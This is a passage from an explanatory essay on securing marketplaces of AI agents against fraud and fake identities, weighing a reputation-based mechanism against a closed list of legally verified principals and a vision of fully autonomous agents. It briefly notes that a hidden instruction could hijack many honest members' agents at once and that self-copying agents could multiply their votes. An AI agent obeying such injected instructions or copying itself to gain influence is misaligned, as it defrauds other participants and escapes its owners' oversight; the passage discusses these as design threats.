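AgentValve doesn't limit the total loss over time. If buyers don't notice bad service before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again and Mallory can repeat the fraud. The network also has to start from agents its designers chose to trust. Many honest payments fail when there are few links. At most half of the requested payments could be routed on a network based on real Ethereum transactions, compared with nearly all in a denser simulated network.

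### The case for a closed list

The marketplace could instead check who its members are before admitting them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tying every agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent can enter a market. The same rule would cover agents that other agents create. If an agent broke the rules, the market could cancel its credentials and freeze its deposit.

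With 301 verified principals, the marketplace could use an ordinary agreement protocol, which would tolerate 100 faulty ones. Mallory would need to control at least 100 principals besides himself to exceed that limit, even if he could replace honest members instead of adding new ones. He might use shell companies at $100 each, but he would leave records that investigators could follow. A ban would also apply to him rather than to one of his agents.

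Vetting doesn't have to slow the agents down, because a firm that has passed the check once can start and stop as many copies as it likes. The list of principals changes only when a firm joins or leaves. Honest members also don't have to keep solving puzzles or raise a large deposit to have an equal vote.

The main disadvantage is that whoever controls the list could exclude competitors, reject people without documents or admit principals that don't exist. Vetting also doesn't stop a hidden instruction from taking over many honest members' agents at once.

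*The Agent Economy* (2026) presents the opposite vision, in which agents have identities independent of any human operator, own their wallets and earn reputations through their work. A marketplace of such agents would have no principals to count. If an agent copied itself, the copy would have much the same claim to a vote as the original, so the marketplace would probably have to weight votes by deposits.

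A marketplace can also keep trade open and restrict only its votes. Any agent could buy if it paid in advance, or sell within a limit on losses, but only vetted principals could vote on the rules and sit on the committee. Sellers who couldn't pass the check could still earn money, but they would have no vote on raising their fees.
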